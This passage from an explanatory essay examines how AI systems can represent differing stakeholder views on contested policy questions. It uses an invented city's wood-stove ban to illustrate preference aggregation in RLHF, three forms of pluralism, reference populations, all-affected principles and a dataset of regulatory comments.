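# Representing stakeholder groups when an AI system assesses contested policy questions

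## Contested policy questions and three ways to represent views on them

A policy question is contested when informed people disagree about what a government or institution should do, at least partly because they weigh values differently. Examples include whether to raise the minimum wage and whether to close a street to cars. People and governments now put such questions to AI systems, chiefly large language models. These are the programs behind chatbots, and they write text in reply to a request, called a prompt. A reply can support one side, describe several, or give no judgment. Pluralistic alignment is the branch of AI research that studies how replies should treat people who disagree. It aims for systems that represent differing human values and perspectives rather than one average of them.

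Suppose a city wants less smoke from wood-burning stoves. It can ban the stoves, phase them out with exemptions, or change nothing. Of its 100 residents, 36 belong to a clean-air group whose first choice is the ban, 33 install or own modern stoves and prefer the phase-out, and 31 live in homes heated with wood and want no change. Each of these is a stakeholder group, meaning people who share a stake in a decision, such as those it would burden or those it would protect. A position is what a person or group says should be done, and no position has a majority in this city.

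### Facts and values

Part of the invented city's question is factual. Measurements and forecasts can help estimate how far winter smoke would fall under each option, what a replacement heater costs, and how many households would ignore a ban. The rest is a question of values, such as how to weigh a neighbour's easier breathing against a poor household's heating bill. *VAL-Bench* (2025), a test of how consistent language models' beliefs are, uses a similar distinction. It counts an issue as divergent when groups disagree because of values, priorities, interpretations or interests, and not just because someone has the facts wrong.

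In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, Friedman (1966) judged that disinterested citizens in Western countries disagreed about economic policy mainly because they predicted different results. He granted that two people may agree on a law's consequences and still differ over whether those consequences are desirable. But he thought both sides of the minimum-wage debate wanted workers to earn a living wage and disagreed about whether a legal minimum would raise poor people's pay or put them out of work. If he was right, an AI system that accurately forecast the effects of policies could settle much of this disagreement.

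Later evidence suggests the opposite, at least for experts. In *Why do Economists Disagree About Policy?*, Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1997) surveyed specialists in labour and public economics at 40 leading American research universities. They asked for opinions on policy proposals, estimates of the relevant quantities, and views on values such as efficiency versus equity. The economists' policy positions correlated more strongly with their values than with their estimates. The survey covered only professors, and the correlation doesn't show that their values caused their positions. Their estimates also varied widely, so they still disagreed in the way Friedman described.

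Values can also influence the estimates. *Motivated political reasoning* (Barron, Becker and Huck, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,863 Americans on six divisive subjects, including migration, abortion and animal welfare. One group reported only its factual beliefs, while another first said how far it agreed with value statements on the same subjects. The two groups' beliefs looked almost identical overall, but on both the left and the right, people who had thought about values first had moved towards the average beliefs of their own political camp. By the same mechanism, a resident who dislikes the stove ban might come to doubt the smoke figures.

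Rein and Schon (1991), in *Frame-reflective policy discourse*, reject the separation of facts from values for the most stubborn controversies, such as those over welfare or nuclear arms. They argue that people construct the problem through frames that already combine facts, values, theories and interests, so they disagree even about what they are disagreeing about. A narrower sense of "frame", more useful for studying AI answers, is the kind of consideration a judgement rests on, such as cost, safety or legality. If the invented clean-air group judges stoves by safety and the wood-heating households judge them by cost, the two groups will want different things measured.

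The objection is fair, but the separation is still useful in practice. If a system gives its forecast of smoke levels separately from its weighing of smoke against heating bills, a reader who rejects the weighing can keep the forecast. The forecast is unlikely to end the dispute, though. The University of Utah's *In defense of facts* points out that even complete agreement about climate science would leave open whether the benefits some people get from the status quo outweigh the costs of change to others.

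### What people ask for

An official preparing for a hearing on stoves might want a summary of the positions and the reasons behind them. A campaigner might want the best argument for one side. The mayor's office might want a forecast of how residents would react to a ban. Any of them, or anyone else, might ask whether the city should adopt one. We can't judge whether a reply is biased without knowing what the person wanted, because a summary should not be one-sided, but the campaigner asked for a one-sided argument.

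Everyday phrasing often leaves it unclear whether a user wants a verdict or a summary. For *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write 2,000 questions about contested American issues in the words a real user might choose. Most follow the pattern "What do you think about X?" That wording suggests the user wants a verdict, though many people who type it would be content with a summary.

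### Training on human ratings

How a model handles an open question like that depends a good deal on its training. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard method. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to imitate good answers that people wrote. They then show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from how it behaved before this step.

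The Bradley-Terry model is the usual formula for linking raters' choices to rewards. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), which depends only on the gap between the rewards. If 60 of 100 raters prefer A, the fitted gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether 60 people firmly want A and 40 firmly want B, or all 100 hardly care and each pick A six times in ten.

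In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a rating but never reaches the reward model, such as who the rater is. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them rate information about a grant for low-income students as unhelpful, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, and the students who needed it lose far more than the others gain. They also prove that a reward model trained on such ratings ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats each of the others. The training therefore applies an aggregation rule, a procedure for combining many people's judgements into one, whether or not the developers chose that rule deliberately.

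Tests of reward models support this worry. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) re-examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters diverged on 39 per cent of the pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other. Reward models trained on these data scored the two answers about as far apart when raters had diverged as when they had agreed, even when trained on every individual rating instead of the majority's choice. Most of the divergence involved length, complexity or an unclear request, so the finding is more about the method than about politics.

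Social groups do differ in their views of more charged material. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Keeping the disagreement by training models on all the ratings cut toxicity by roughly 53 per cent more than training them on majority votes.

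Raters can disagree without holding different values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some ratings express stable preferences and others express none, because people will answer a question they have no view on. Raters can also choose only among the answers they are shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the choices of 15,000 people in five countries with the replies of 21 language models, and found that the models' English replies aligned with only 41 per cent of the human preferences. If every candidate answer about stoves recommends some restriction, the 31 residents of the invented city who heat with wood cannot record what they want.

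Asking raters for a single winner can even exaggerate the conflict, because a rater who picks A over B may still find B acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants marked each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people assigned to each prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts, two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three people, but a single-winner rule would keep only one. The study is small, and two out of three is a low threshold.

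### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) proposed three alternatives to seeking one best answer and gave them the names that researchers now use.

Overton pluralism means giving the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window" in political science, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Designers may add restrictions, such as for safety. In the invented city, an Overton-pluralistic reply includes the ban, the phase-out and no change, with the reasons for each. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this approach for advice. They also warn of false balance, where a weakly supported view gets the same standing as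 a well-supported one, and suggest reporting how well supported each answer is.

Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a stated perspective when asked to. The perspective may be that of a group or a school of thought, or it may be based on a single value. If asked to answer as one of the wood-heating households, the system argues for no change, using reasons those households would recognise as their own. This approach suits the campaigner's speech, role play and personal assistants. Somebody must decide which perspectives are off limits, and a label as broad as "rural residents" can lead the system to stereotype.

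Distributional pluralism means giving answers in the same proportions as a stated population gives them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an opinion held by 70 per cent of people, which the model produces 70 per cent of the time. Asked about stoves a thousand times, the system would favour the ban about 360 times, the phase-out about 330 times and no change about 310 times. Researchers want this property for simulating populations and trying out surveys, and it is the closest of the three to what the mayor's office needs for its forecast. The drawback is that the system would express a common but harmful opinion as often as people hold it.

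Training on ratings seems to make models worse at matching the proportions of answers in a population. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after this training with survey answers from the United States, using a distance on which zero means identical proportions. The distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma, both now old models.

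A system can have any one of these properties and lack the other two. Three imaginary systems for the stove question show how.

- One always lists all three options with their reasons, even when a user asks it to speak for the clean-air group. It is Overton-pluralistic. It cannot be steered, and its replies do not match the residents' proportions, because each resident gives one answer and the system gives three every time.
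- Another picks one option at random, with chances of 36, 33 and 31 per cent, and argues for it. It matches the population. A user who asks once sees a single view, and instructions to take another have no effect.
- The last speaks convincingly for whichever group the user names, and recommends the ban whenever the user names none. It is steerable, but 64 of the 100 residents would never find their first choice in its default answer.

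Sorensen and colleagues doubt that a single model can always meet all three definitions. The definitions conflict most when the system is given only the question, because it must then either list the options or pick one. A system that responds differently to different requests could come closer to meeting all three, and some existing designs pursue more than one. None of the three produces a verdict, so the city also needs a rule for choosing between positions. That rule may have to use the groups' full rankings as well as their first choices.

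### The reference population

Each definition leaves open whose judgements count. If an answer is reasonable only when significant parts of a population agree, the population still has to be specified, and so do the people who can judge whether a speech is faithful to the clean-air group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) therefore separates what a model should do with disagreement from whose judgements define success. A system's reference population is the people whose judgements decide whether it has represented views correctly. It may be a whole population, the people of one country or region, or a subgroup such as an age band.

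A reply that is correct for one reference population can be wrong for another. With all 100 residents of the invented city as the reference, the ban is the most popular answer. Suppose the council instead consults only the installers and owners of modern stoves and the wood-heating households, a total of 64 people. The phase-out now has 52 per cent support, no change has 48 per cent, and the ban has none. A system tuned to the whole city would misstate this group's views, and a summary that covered the ban would report a position that nobody in the group prefers. Measuring the system cannot settle which reference is right, because that depends on who deserves inclusion.

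Each kind of pluralism also requires different evidence. For Overton pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani ask for a set of positions that people support or regard as defensible, since a model can generate many views that nobody holds. Steerable pluralism requires independent evidence about the perspective, because a model may change its answer sharply when a group is mentioned and still be following a stereotype. Distributional pluralism requires survey data on the share of people who hold each view, and these data have sampling error. Much of the research is less specific. Of 70 related works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed up to October 2026, 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and a reference population grounded in human data. Only four of those 29 tested Overton pluralism, all against a population as a whole.

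A system can closely match the views of a whole population while completely misrepresenting groups within it. For example, when the stove system simulates the city's residents, it might answer "no change" for the clean-air group's 36 members and "ban" for the 31 wood-heating residents. Its totals would then be 31 for the ban, 33 for the phase-out and 36 for no change, while the true figures are 36, 33 and 31. Changing five answers out of a hundred would correct the totals, but the system would have reversed the positions of 67 residents, and only a group-by-group comparison would reveal this.

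## Whose views should be represented

The argument for representing more than one view on a contested policy question has three premises.

1. Reasonable people go on disagreeing about values, even after they have shared their evidence and arguments.
2. One AI system serves people on all sides of the disagreement.
3. Imposing one side's values on the others needs a justification that the others could accept.

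If all three premises are true, developers whose system always answers from one side's values owe a justification to everyone who doesn't share those values, and on a contested question they usually don't have one. The simplest remedy is to represent the other views too. Political philosophers developed these premises for governments and laws, and each needs some adjustment before it applies to a chatbot.

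### Why disagreement lasts

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, the political philosopher Rawls (1997) starts from the premise that free institutions normally produce conflicting religious, philosophical and moral doctrines, and that reasonable people hold them. He calls this the fact of reasonable pluralism. Lasting disagreement is therefore not a sign that somebody is stupid or selfish.

Rawls explained reasonable disagreement by what he called the burdens of judgment, which are listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*. Evidence is often complex and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations matter still weigh them differently, partly because their life experiences differ. Concepts are vague in hard cases. There are often good considerations on both sides that are hard to combine, and no institution can realise every value at once. Most of this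 applies to the invented stove ban. A resident who grew up with asthma and one who grew up in a cold house can read the same smoke study carefully and honestly and still want different policies.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, criticise the opposite belief, that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up agreeing on a single ethics. They call this belief the Axiom of Rational Convergence and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Geometers can keep or replace Euclid's axiom and still get a consistent geometry, and Leibo and colleagues suspect that AI safety researchers can similarly do without the assumption of convergence. They also cite research on disagreements that persist despite education, information and time to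 think. One of their examples is fairness, which some people take to mean equal shares and others take to mean shares according to need, effort or social rank.

This evidence can't refute the axiom, because the axiom is about ideal conditions that nobody has observed. People also sometimes come to agree. For example, hardly anyone now defends slavery in public. And some lasting disagreement isn't reasonable, since Barron and colleagues found in their experiment that thinking about values pulled people's factual beliefs towards their own political camp. But the argument works with a much weaker claim than Leibo and colleagues make. If the invented city's council must vote before next winter, it is enough that the disagreement will outlast the decision, which even someone who expects everyone to agree eventually can accept.

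Leibo and colleagues go further and largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion, because standards of good evidence also vary between cultures. The argument for pluralism doesn't need this claim and is stronger without it. If a smoke forecast depended on culture as much as the weighing of smoke against heating bills does, there would be little point in giving the two separately. Leibo and colleagues still use a version of the distinction when they separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values.

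### One system for everyone

The second premise describes how companies supply chatbots now, and that could change. To change it, Leibo and colleagues propose giving systems more information about the setting they work in, letting communities shape the norms of the systems they use, having systems keep learning from feedback, and sharing decisions about how a system should behave among users, developers, platforms and regulators. They argue that a single system for every setting ends up bland because its designers must choose defaults that suit the strictest setting.

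The assistant that advises the invented city's council can't take one group's side, because the council makes one decision for everybody. If each group had its own assistant, none of those assistants would have to represent the other groups. The clean-air group's assistant could help the group argue for the ban. The groups' assistants might share an underlying model. Leibo and colleagues allow for this, with the model's provider setting basic safety limits and other developers adapting the model.

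In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) doubts that anyone can divide advanced AI neatly by country. He compares it to the internet, whose basic design still has effects everywhere despite governments' attempts to localise it. The second premise is therefore strongest for shared models and systems that advise public bodies, and weakest for an assistant that a group has chosen for itself.

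### Does an answer impose anything?

The third premise comes from Rawls's criterion of reciprocity. People who propose terms of cooperation must think it reasonable for others to accept those terms as free and equal citizens, and not because someone dominates or manipulates them. A law can still bind citizens who would have preferred a different one, provided that officials sincerely believe their reasons for it are sufficient and reasonably think that other citizens might accept those reasons.

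Rawls applied this demand to judges, government officials and candidates for office, and expressly not to media of any kind. He also limited it to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, while a stove ban is ordinary legislation. Coercion was central to his reasoning too. In a passage quoted in *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, he describes political power as "always coercive power backed by the government's use of sanctions". A chatbot can't impose sanctions, and a resident who dislikes its answer can end the chat. So Rawls's theory gives some support to the premise when a system drafts the council's decision, but very little when it chats with a resident about stoves.

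Gabriel extends the idea to technology. He argues that developers who designed AI around a single moral doctrine would impose its values on people who reject it, and that with powerful technologies this could lead to domination. "Impose" is a strong word for advice people can ignore, but it fits better if the same system advises most of the people in a dispute and they can't easily tell that it leans one way.

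Gabriel considers three fair ways of choosing principles for AI that people with different views could accept. They might already agree on some principles for different reasons, which Rawls calls an overlapping consensus, and human rights are the leading candidate. They might ask what they would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Or they might discuss the matter and vote. None of these would let developers build one answer about stoves into a system. Human rights probably leave all three options for stoves open. Behind the veil, residents would want to protect whoever ends up worst off, but they could still disagree about whether that is a person with asthma or a family that can't afford another heater. A vote would settle the matter for the city, but voters need to hear about the options first.

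Critics argue that the demand for acceptable justifications is self-defeating, because not everyone accepts that demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. One is that the demand applies only to coercion, and doesn't itself coerce anybody. The other is that the demand follows from ideals people share, such as respect for persons. But an ideal strong enough to support the demand may not be one that everybody shares.

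Another difficulty is deciding who counts as "the others." Racists may never accept a law against discrimination, so most theories consider what suitably reasonable people would accept. The more these imagined people differ from real citizens, the less their acceptance means to the citizens who must live with the rule. These are serious problems for a complete theory of when laws are legitimate. The argument about AI can use the weaker premise that developers who can't justify an AI system's lean to the people it disadvantages should at least make sure that users hear the other views.

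### What if one side is simply right?

Gabriel gives two replies to the objection that some moral views are correct and a system that has the right answer should give it. First, no moral theory anyone can now point to is likely to contain the whole truth. The main Western candidates either have implications that strike most people as wrong in some situations or leave too much undecided. Second, even if we did find the true theory, we probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so building it into AI would still mean imposing it.

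The second part of this reply is weaker than the first. Opponents of slavery were right to end it without first persuading the slaveholders. Rawls would agree, since he implies that no reason for holding people as slaves could satisfy the criterion of reciprocity. His theory therefore rules out slavery, as well as denying people religious liberty or denying women the vote, without relying on any one doctrine's account of moral truth. Developers don't need a complete moral theory to reject one side in the clearest cases, but they would need one to do so on the stove ban, and they have much less reason to be confident in such a theory.

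Gabriel also warns that whole societies make moral mistakes. People in the past accepted serious injustices, and we may be doing the same, so he thinks it would be wrong to tie AI too closely to present-day morality. This is a reason to include minority views, some of which may turn out to be correct, and to consider views beyond those people hold today.

None of this requires relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to a culture or a person. A system can accurately report why 31 residents of the invented city oppose any change without saying that they are right. Its developers and users can all believe that exactly one position is correct. The third premise is itself a moral claim, and it is meant to apply even to people whose culture approves of imposing its values on others. Gabriel explicitly rejects naive cultural relativism and thinks AI may need constraints against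 oppressive practices even where a society widely supports them. Which views are too unreasonable or false to include is a separate question.

Like Gabriel, Leibo and colleagues deny that they are relativists. They call their approach pragmatism and say that researchers can rigorously study methods of managing conflict, whatever norms a community has. This defence is less convincing than Gabriel's because they also describe morality as a human construction with no deeper reality behind it. However, the three premises don't depend on that description.

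### Criteria for who counts

The argument so far supports representing several views but leaves open whose. Democratic theorists face a similar problem, which they call the boundary problem, when they ask who should be able to vote in a state's elections. *Proximity Principle Adieu* criticises that name for suggesting that the answer depends first of all on lines on a map. For the invented stove ban, six criteria for choosing whose views to represent give quite different lists.

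| Criterion | Who is on the list | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the decision affects | All 100 residents, people downwind in the next town, firewood sellers and stove makers elsewhere | Hardly anyone |
| Everyone subject to the rule | All 100 residents, visitors, and landlords abroad who own homes in the city | The next town and outside suppliers |
| Those with most at stake | People with lung disease, households that can't afford another heater | People who light a stove for pleasure or barely notice the smoke |
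| Citizens, in proportion to their numbers | Every resident with a vote | Foreign residents and everyone outside the city |
| Experts | Lung doctors, air-quality scientists, heating engineers, economists | Nearly all the residents |
| Organised groups that turn up | The clean-air group, a stove installers' association | The wood-heating households, who have no organisation |

The first criterion is the all-affected principle, which holds that a person should have a say on a decision if and only if the decision affects her interests (Angell and Huseby 2020, *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*). The intuition behind it is that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives (Warren 2017, *The All Affected Interests Principle*).

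Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, defends a version of the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. States usually give the vote to people who share a territory or a history, which Goodin thinks makes sense only because such people tend to affect one another's interests. He also prefers the principle to including only the people a rule binds. For example, a government's fishing quota binds only its own fishermen, but it affects everyone else who fishes the same waters.

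Goodin then points out that whom a decision affects depends on what people decide. A firewood seller outside the invented city loses customers if the council bans stoves, but not if it leaves the rules alone. The council would therefore have to decide before it knew who was entitled to take part. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, compared with the way things are now. But who could be affected also depends on which options the council considers. If it could add a subsidy for gas heaters, workers in a distant gas field would have a stake too. Goodin concludes that the principle, taken all the way, would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". He accepts this as the ideal but admits that it is impossible in practice. As a substitute, he suggests international law that would compensate people for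 the effects of decisions made elsewhere.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's expansive reading of the all-affected principle is the only coherent one, but argues that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of setting the boundaries of a democracy. *Equity Social Justice and the All Affected Principle* ties inclusion to people's essential interests in developing themselves and determining their own lives. That shortens the list of people to include, but people will disagree about which interests are essential. Heating your home surely qualifies, but selling firewood to one more city may not.

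Goodin's conclusion is a much bigger problem for voting than for an AI system's summary. Mentioning the next town takes one sentence and gives its residents no power over the city, so a summary can include people who shouldn't have a vote. It still can't include everybody, because readers would stop reading. The system therefore needs a way to decide whom to mention first and at greatest length.

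The obvious basis for deciding whose views to represent is how much each person has at stake. Angell and Huseby argue that people's say should grow in proportion to how much a decision affects them. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each person badly needs a different proposal and is mildly against the other two. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, but if votes are weighted by stakes, all three pass and everyone gets what matters most to them. Angell and Huseby also agree with the philosophers Brighouse and Fleurbaey that giving people equal power shows them equal respect only when their stakes are roughly equal. When stakes are very unequal, it lets people who hardly care overrule people who care a great deal.

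The usual worry about giving people more influence when they have more at stake is that this favors the rich, who have more property to lose. Angell and Huseby answer that a large sum of money isn't the same as a strong interest, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. A poor community's traditional site could therefore count for more than a billionaire's investment. They admit that some rich people would still end up with more influence than some poor people. Using this approach in an AI system also requires someone to measure the stakes, which is difficult because groups have an incentive to exaggerate their own, and because a resident's cough and a family's heating bill have no common unit. It may still be possible to rank the stakes roughly without assigning precise weights.

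Representing the people subject to the rule fits well with Rawls's concern about coercion, since they would have to obey it. This criterion can include surprisingly many people, because a state's laws often bind foreigners who had no part in making them. But it leaves out people in the next town, who may breathe as much of the smoke as anyone in the city.

Counting only citizens is simple and easy to check. If 10 of the 31 wood-heating residents in the invented city are foreign nationals without a vote, 90 citizens are left, of whom 40 per cent prefer the ban, about 37 per cent the phase-out and 23 per cent no change. These figures are right for predicting a referendum, but not for describing whom a ban would hurt, because they leave out nearly a third of the wood-heating residents, who need to heat their homes as much as the citizens do.

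Experts know more than other people about smoke and heaters, and a system should rely on them for those facts, but they have no special authority on how to weigh smoke against money. The survey by Fuchs and colleagues suggests that a summary of what "experts recommend" about stoves may present the experts' values as findings.

Organised groups are the easiest to represent because they publish statements and attend hearings. Households that heat with wood have good reason to organise, but any household that did the work would share the benefit with all the others. A model that learns about the dispute mostly from published text is likely to encounter the views of the clean-air group and the installers' association often, and those of the households hardly ever. Representing groups by how organised they are is the least justified of the six criteria, but a system may default to it if nobody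 chooses another.

Whose views an AI system should represent depends on what the user asked for. To forecast a referendum, it should look at the views of eligible voters. To summarise what a ban would do, it should start with everyone the ban might affect and give most space to those with most at stake. For a smoke forecast, it should consult experts.

### Children, foreigners, future people and animals

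Some people affected by a decision cannot take part in it, and for some of them the only obstacle is legal. According to *Proximity Principle Adieu*, not everyone inside a state's borders is entitled to vote, and those excluded include children and foreigners who are just passing through. But foreigners have views and can explain them. A system can survey the invented city's foreign residents or quote the people of the next town, just as it would anyone else.

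Children are harder to represent than adults. Suppose the 100 residents counted so far are all adults, and 25 children live with them. The children's lungs are still developing, so smoke may harm them more than it harms their parents. Their parents would normally speak for them, but a mother who heats with wood has to consider her fuel bill as well as her child's cough. A 15-year-old can have a considered position on stoves, which a system can report, but a two-year-old has an interest in clean air and a warm bedroom without having a position on either.

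This difference between having interests and having a position matters even more for future people. They have no opinions yet, so no survey can include them. If the all-affected principle covers them, it requires the impossible. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö avoids the problem by arguing that we can't affect people who live several generations from now. Although this sounds absurd, because pollution can last for centuries, the well-known non-identity problem offers a route to a similar conclusion. A large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations it changes which people exist. Those people can't complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born.

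Tännsjö's argument, if it works, shows only that the principle doesn't require us to give distant generations a say. It doesn't make the distant future irrelevant. A city can still choose whether to leave clean or poisoned ground to whoever lives there, and many people think leaving clean ground is better even if it benefits nobody in particular. Besides, in the stove case most of the smoke will harm people who are alive now or will be born soon.

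A list of stakeholder groups can represent animals poorly, and this is clearest when the practice in question harms them directly. For a proposal to ban cages for egg-laying hens, the list might contain farmers, shops, people who buy eggs and animal-welfare campaigners. The hens are the reason for the proposal, but only the campaigners represent them. The number of campaigners does not reflect how many hens there are or how much they suffer, so a system could represent every human group perfectly and still give a poor account of what is at stake.

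Whether the hens are included depends on the criterion. Angell and Huseby write about persons and base the principle on personal autonomy, people's ability to shape their own lives, which is hard to apply to a hen. A principle based only on having interests would include the hens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the treatment of animals and of future generations among the questions that public reason may be unable to answer, because the answers seem to depend on disputed claims about moral status. People who agree that needless harm is wrong may still disagree about whether a particular creature can suffer.

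A system can represent those who can't state their own views, such as hens affected by a ban on cages, by separating their interests from people's positions on the ban. It can report what researchers know about how cages affect hens as part of the facts, and attribute each position to the people who hold it. It shouldn't write a speech in the hens' voice, because nobody can ask hens whether the speech is accurate, as one could ask farmers about a speech written for them. The same method works for very young children and future people.

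### Who draws the groups

So far, each resident in the stove example has belonged to exactly one group, but real groups overlap. Wu and Bodhwani point out that results from overlapping groups can't be combined as if the groups were separate. Suppose that 20 residents of the invented city have lung disease, of whom 12 belong to the clean-air group and eight heat with wood. If a system adds "people with lung disease" as a fourth group and totals the four groups' first choices, it counts 120 people instead of 100, with 48 for the ban, 39 for no change and 33 for the phase-out. The phase-out has dropped from second place to third, although nobody has changed their mind. The fourth group is worth describing because its members have a lot at stake, but its first choices can't be added to the total.

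Labels also hide differences within a group. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using attributes such as country or age to define and check a reference population, without assuming that a group has a single standard viewpoint. The eight people who have lung disease and heat with wood are an example, because anyone who knew only about their illness would probably guess that they want a ban. Smaller, more specific groups may hide fewer differences, but they leave fewer people to ask. In a city of 100, a group such as "tenants over 60 who heat with wood" might be two people, and surveying them would reveal little about anybody else.

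Spokespeople may not represent everyone on their side. The 33 residents who prefer the phase-out include both installers and owners of modern stoves, and the installers have an association that attends every hearing. The association might press for a phase-out that makes everyone buy a new stove within five years, while the owners might only want to keep the stoves they have. If the system treats the association's statement as the view of all 33, it presents a business interest as public opinion. It is safer to attribute the statement to the association and say whether anyone has asked the owners.

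In all these examples, somebody has already decided which groups exist. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that this decision can settle part of a dispute before anyone gives an opinion. He calls the problem ontological flattening, in which designers turn a contested idea, such as safety or inclusion, into a fixed technical category that is treated as neutral, and the people it affects have no real way to challenge it. A system can then give many different answers that all assume the same category. Mushkani distinguishes this outcome pluralism, which concerns only a system's outputs, from procedural pluralism, in which the people affected also have some power over the categories, the evidence and how the system combines judgements.

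Different ways of grouping the same 100 people in the invented city could all be accurate yet draw attention to different issues. The example divides them by the kind of stove they own, which makes the dispute look like one about technology and makes replacing old stoves with modern ones seem the natural solution. Dividing them by income would make heating bills dominate the summary, and dividing them by neighbourhood would make the main issue who breathes whose smoke.

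Mushkani draws on three projects he worked on, all about city streets and public spaces. In the first, 30 community organisations helped produce 634 ideas about what makes a public space good. Workshops reduced these to six criteria, including safety, comfort and inclusivity, and participants compared pairs of computer-generated images. People preferred the images from a model trained on these comparisons to those from the original model. Participants had often marked a pair as neutral, but the training used majority votes to turn their judgements into a preference for one image. A neutral mark might mean that the image didn't show enough, or that its good and bad points balanced out.

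The second project used ratings of 20 streets to train a model that then scored about 45,000 street images for inclusivity. Participants had associated inclusivity with qualities such as acceptance and belonging, which a photograph hardly shows, and Mushkani warns that the model can shift the meaning of inclusivity towards how attractive a street looks. In the third project, 12 people described 100 street scenes so that researchers could test whether AI models would describe them the same way. On some questions the participants disagreed with one another more than chance would predict, so those questions had no reliable right answer to test the models against.

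This evidence is limited. The projects all concern images of cities, and Mushkani presents them as illustrations, not proof. He also hasn't shown that his proposed auditing method leads to better decisions. But the stove example supports the same point without them, and so does a related problem in the theory of public reason. People can agree that harm is wrong and still disagree about whether hate speech is a form of harm, so whoever defines "harm" for the system has already answered much of the question.

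Every system needs categories, and Mushkani accepts simplified ones if their scope is limited, if the designers explain them and record known alternatives and dissent, and if the people they affect can appeal or have them changed. He also sets limits on what people may demand. For instance, a model of public space shouldn't adopt a definition of safety that treats the mere presence of marginalised people as a danger.

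Giving affected people power over the categories raises Goodin's problem again, because someone must first decide who is affected. Goodin observes that people can't choose an electorate democratically, since they would need an electorate to do it. Mushkani proposes keeping such decisions open to revision. In the invented city, the system's operators could publish the list of groups, with a reason for each one, before the summary goes to the council. A resident could then point out that the list omits tenants, who breathe the smoke and pay the bills but don't choose the heater. The city would still have to name an official to decide on such requests and require that official to answer them.

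## How opposed groups judge the same proposal

In 2020, Americans argued over a real rule much like the invented stove ban. Stricter emission limits for new wood heaters took effect that May. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Wood Stove / Wood Heater Regulations* (2018) says industry worried that manufacturers wouldn't have time to develop and certify new models and deliver them to shops. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed letting shops sell some older models for two more years, but decided against this in April 2020. HPBA (2020), the trade association for stove makers and sellers, complained that the agency had ignored "real world impacts on small businesses". When the EPA then proposed six and a half extra months, NACAA (2020), the association of air-pollution agencies, replied that shops claimed to have lost only two months of sales, and that woodsmoke seriously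 threatens public health.

The industry association wanted more time and the air agencies' association didn't. The first judged the rule by its cost to small firms, and the second by its effect on health. They also relied on different evidence, and neither side's evidence resolved the other's concern. For example, a shopkeeper can't use proof that smoke damages lungs to decide what to do with unsold stoves. A summary that gave only the two positions on timing would leave out most of this dispute.

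### The DOCKET dataset

American federal agencies must usually publish a proposed rule, let anyone comment on it, and consider the comments before making it final. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million of these comments, which people and organisations sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, along with 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final ones. Most of its results rest on about 8.3 million readable comments from the government's main portal. About 30.6 million of the comments went to the Federal Communications Commission through its own website, and the researchers haven't yet run their full analysis on comments from such separate systems.

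Language models did nearly all the reading. GPT-5-mini split each proposed rule into provisions, single statements of what somebody must, may or must not do. Other software grouped near-identical comments, so that a form letter counted once however many people sent it. The largest group contained 98,422 comments. Llama-3.3-70B then split a representative comment from each group into claims, each making one point. For example, a letter from the American Civil Liberties Union about exempting a government database from privacy law became five claims. To match claims to provisions, one program found texts with similar meanings, a second scored the likely pairs, and GPT-5-mini selected the pairs that matched. This produced just over a million links.

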